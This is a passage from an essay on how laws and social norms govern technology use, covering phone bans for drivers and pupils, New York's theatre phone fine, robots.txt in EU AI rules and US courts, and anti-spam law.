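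The drop in calls did not clearly reduce crashes. *Bans reduce phone use, but what about crashes?*, an article by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports no matching fall in insurance claims. Later evidence is more encouraging. *The association between strengthened cellphone laws and police-reported rear-end crash rates* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2023) compares California, Oregon and Washington, which broadened their bans in 2017, with Colorado and Idaho. Rear-end crashes fell by 8% in Washington but did not change in California, according to IIHS's *More sweeping cellphone laws reduce crash rates*. Rear-end crashes with injuries fell by 11% in Washington and 9% in Oregon.

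The wording of the laws may account for part of the difference. GHSA's *New Research Encourages States to Adopt Comprehensive Cell Phone Laws*, from an association of state highway safety offices, notes that Washington and Oregon banned holding a phone at all, even at a red light. California banned "holding and using" one and did not say whether the ban applied during a brief stop. A police officer can see that a driver is holding a phone much more easily than what the driver is doing with it. But with only three states, other differences between them could also explain the results.

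Many American drivers still text at the wheel despite thinking it dangerous. Zhang and Steinbach (2026) surveyed 2,699 drivers in summer 2025 for the *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*. Ninety-three per cent thought texting or emailing while driving was very or extremely dangerous, but 28% had texted while driving in the past month. Only 7% did not rate it that dangerous, so at least 21% of drivers, or three-quarters of those who texted, did so despite thinking it very or extremely dangerous.

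In Bicchieri's terms, drivers have the normative expectation but lack the empirical one. Most believed that people important to them would disapprove, but 88% said that drivers in their neighbourhood used phones at the wheel. Those who saw more risky driving around them also admitted to more of it themselves, though this may be because people who text assume that everyone does. Only a third thought they would be caught. Sixty per cent believed they handled distractions better than other drivers, so many may think the rule is sensible but meant for others. Even so, 83% supported a legal ban on holding a phone to talk.

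### Phones in schools

House rules on phones often failed in schools too, even though teachers can see pupils far better than police can see drivers. In a 2023 Pew survey, 72% of American high school teachers called phone distraction a major problem. When each teacher decides how strict to be, the strict ones face most of the arguments. Parents may also want their child to have a phone as long as the other children have theirs.

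In 2023, Florida passed the first statewide restriction on phones in schools. By August 2025, the Associated Press had counted 35 states with laws or rules limiting phones and other devices in school. Many of these laws require school districts to adopt a policy but let them decide the details, so a teacher can blame the state for a rule that the school still enforces.

Studies of school phone bans mostly find small gains in learning or none. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy found in *Ill Communication* (2016) that bans at English schools raised test scores by about 0.06 standard deviations, and by 0.14 among the lowest-achieving pupils. A later Swedish study found no effect. In Florida, David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban, especially among Black students, and that test scores improved slightly in the second.

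The study with the strongest design is a randomised trial in India by Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025), with nearly 17,000 students at ten colleges. Collecting phones before class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Younger pupils may respond differently.

Supporters of the laws also hope for better mental health, but the evidence for that is weaker. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English secondary schools and found no difference in wellbeing between pupils at strict and permissive schools. Pupils at strict schools used their phones less during the school day, but not significantly less overall.

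### The $50 theatre fine

In February 2003 the New York City Council banned mobile phone use during public performances, overriding the veto of Mayor Michael Bloomberg, who had objected that the city could not enforce the law. The law set a $50 fine and exempted emergency calls.

He was largely right. A police officer would have to be in the theatre already, or arrive before the call ended, and then find the right seat. Audiences already disapproved of ringing phones, and theatres could already ask people to leave. When an iPhone interrupted Mahler's Ninth at the New York Philharmonic in 2012, the law was nearly nine years old, but the owner's immediate punishment was being shouted at by other people. Three years later, the actor Patti LuPone took a phone from an audience member who was texting during a play.

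The law may have helped a little by giving ushers something to cite, as railway announcements did for Japanese passengers. But a notice from the theatre could do the same. Some performers now have venues lock phones in pouches at the door, which stops people from using them during the show and doesn't require police.

### Laws that borrow robots.txt

European lawmakers used an existing norm. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer), unless the copyright owner has reserved that right. Owners can reserve it for online material by machine-readable means. The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

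The EU's code of practice for these companies, published in July 2025, commits signatories to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, as defined in RFC 9309. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still respect rights holders' reservations, but has to show in another way how it does so.

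Koster's 1994 request to a mailing list has thus acquired some legal force. But the commitment concerns crawlers that gather material for data mining and model training. It does not clearly cover a user-triggered fetcher such as ChatGPT-User, so OpenAI can keep the commitment and still claim its exemption.

An American court gave robots.txt less weight. The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag and Mashable, sued OpenAI in 2025 for copying its articles. One claim relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis argued that robots.txt was such a measure and that OpenAI's crawler had circumvented it.

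In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. The comparison is hard to dispute, since the file blocks nothing. Stein did not decide whether copying the articles infringed copyright. But his ruling gives American site owners a reason to replace the file with a login page, which also keeps out human readers.

### What separates the cases

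A statute can add a second sanction to the one that other people impose. If *p*₁ and *s*₁ are the chance and severity of a social sanction, and *p*₂ and *s*₂ those of a legal one, a self-interested person complies when

*p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ > *g*.

In a theatre, the first term usually exceeds *g* already, so the fine hardly matters. For a driver alone in a car, the first term is close to zero. Suppose reading a message immediately is worth $1 to the driver and the fine is $100. If police catch one breach in 500, the expected fine is 20 cents and the driver reads the message. If a campaign raises that rate to one in 80, the expected fine is $1.25, which is enough to deter the driver. This fits the rebound in New York.

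Four features of the conduct help to explain the different outcomes:

| Conduct | Harm | Who bears it | Can others see a breach? | Gain from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited email | Tiny per message, large in total | Recipients and their providers | They see the message but often can't trace the sender | High |
| Phone use at the wheel | Injury or death | Often other road users | Seldom | Small |
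| Phone use in class | Lost learning | The pupil and classmates | Usually | Small |
| Phone use in a theatre | A spoiled performance | The audience and actors | At once | Very small |
| Crawling against robots.txt | Lost income and control | Site owners | Only if the crawler identifies itself | High |

Legislatures have the best reasons to act when harm is severe or falls on people outside the group. Those people can't rely on the group's own norms to protect them. Road users, for example, can't rebuke every driver who passes them. Whether a statute then works depends largely on whether anyone can see a breach. Breaches are also hard to see in life insurance, where Australia eventually replaced the industry's promise with a criminal offence.

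Profit from breaking a norm raises *g* and also pays for lobbyists. No industry made money from texting at the wheel, so the laws against it became stricter over time. Unsolicited email was profitable for marketers, and Congress passed a law they could accept. When breaking a norm is profitable, a new statute may therefore be weaker than the norm, especially if it overrides stricter local laws.

These are only five cases, and the theatre ban fits the pattern badly, because the city legislated against a minor harm that audiences were already policing. It may have done so because the law cost little and almost nobody stood to lose from it.

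### Whether the norms came first

Several legal scholars think the law applied to new technology from the start, whereas the account so far assumes that norms governed it until the law arrived. In *The Myth of Private Ordering*, Radin and Wagner (1998) answer writers who wanted the internet to run on contracts and customs without the state. They point out that a contract is of little use unless somebody enforces it, and that courts also decide when fraud or duress makes it void. Without a state, a person unfairly excluded by a group has no outside body to appeal to.

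Their main example is the domain name, such as stanford.edu. At first, names were free to anyone who asked, and the engineers who ran the system thought it inappropriate to talk about owning them. Once businesses arrived, people registered famous trademarks as names and offered to sell them to the trademarks' owners. One man asked the camera company Panavision for $13,000 and lost in federal court. The registrar, Network Solutions, wrote its own dispute policy in 1995 but left the final decision to the courts when somebody sued. The company owed its position to an agreement with the National Science Foundation worth $42 million over 57 months.

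Netanel's *Cyberspace Self-Governance* (2000) agrees that the internet was "firmly embedded in a foundation of state institutions, subsidies, and law". It also disputes the idea that users consent to a group's rules because they can always leave. If leaving is easy, membership changes too fast for the group to form stable norms, and if it is hard, dissenters need protection from the group. Usenet had the first problem when AOL's subscribers arrived. Open-source programmers may have the second, since newcomers can't easily find another project like the one whose maintainers shut them out, if that project is an important one.

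Providers could also use the law against spammers. In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), a federal court in Ohio ordered a bulk emailer to stop sending advertisements to CompuServe's customers. CompuServe had told the company to stop and had tried to filter its messages, but the company disguised their origin. The court applied trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with somebody's movable property, because the messages took up disk space and processing power on CompuServe's computers. By 2001 Gavin and colleagues were citing such lawsuits as one of the risks of spamming. A provider that blocked a spammer was therefore also exercising a property right that a court would defend.

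This criticism defeats the claim that online communities could do without the state, but it does much less to show that norms were unimportant. Property law allowed CompuServe to refuse messages, but Usenet's volunteers decided without it that twenty copies were too many. Ellickson's ranchers owned their cattle under state law and still used their own rule to settle the damage. Radin and Wagner themselves expected most systems to mix law and custom, and wanted scholars to discuss which mixtures work. In their abstract, they call for minimum worldwide standards of due process, which would leave most rules to private groups while limiting how those groups could treat the people they exclude.

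Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, objects to the phrase "law lag". People who use it assume that law must catch up with technology, as if nobody had chosen technology's direction. Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that Asilomar is a poor model because the scientists there defined the problem as laboratory safety, which left the public little chance to discuss whether the research was desirable. Talk of lag can also give legislatures an excuse not to act, if they believe they can never catch up.

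Jasanoff's point fits 23andMe, which sold health tests for six years before the FDA acted under an existing law. It fits phone use while driving less well, since New York's legislators acted while phones were still spreading. Some delay in legislating is also useful. The American College of Medical Genetics dropped its unpopular rule about unrequested findings within about a year, and a legislature would probably have taken longer to repeal a similar law.

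Kaminski (2021), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, summarises the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg's view that repeated practices become customs, then agreements and finally law, as they did among medieval merchants. The European treatment of robots.txt followed that path, but CAN-SPAM did the reverse. Kaminski adds that every law assumes a typical situation, and that a change in how people use technology can defeat the law's purpose by altering that situation. The EU's code, for example, assumes a crawler collecting training material, not an assistant that looks up pages on request.

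### Whether general law is enough

Perhaps legislatures should mostly leave new technology alone if old law already covers it. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that judges can handle almost any invention with the general common law, the rules on contracts, property and wrongful harm that courts develop case by case. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. The printing press, comic books and video games all went through it. The resulting statutes tend to favour big companies, partly because those companies help write them and partly because small competitors can't afford to comply. The social network Bluesky, for instance, withdrew from Mississippi over a law that required it to verify users' ages.

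CAN-SPAM supports much of this argument. Marketers shaped the statute, few spammers obeyed it, and Congress left the states' general law on trespass, contract and tort in place because that law was still useful. Amazon has likewise turned from a computer-crime statute to contract law in its case against Perplexity.

The common law mostly acts after the damage, and only if somebody sues. A court can award damages against a texting driver, but that does not help the person the driver killed. It can also leave real annoyances without a remedy. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel workers and ignored the company's demand to stop. California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that this was not trespass, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor slowed them down.

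A lawsuit also has to be worth its cost. If a spammer sends a message to a million people and wastes a minute of each person's time, the total is almost 17,000 hours, but no single recipient has lost enough to pay for a lawyer. CompuServe could sue because it carried messages for a great many customers. Class actions can sometimes combine small losses, but only if the victims can identify someone to sue.

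Dickinson allows for new statutes but wants them to be rare, modest and general. A ban on holding a phone while driving is fairly modest and general, since it applies to every driver and every model of phone. It has outlasted the flip phones that New York's legislators had in mind, whereas a law that named particular devices would have needed constant revision.
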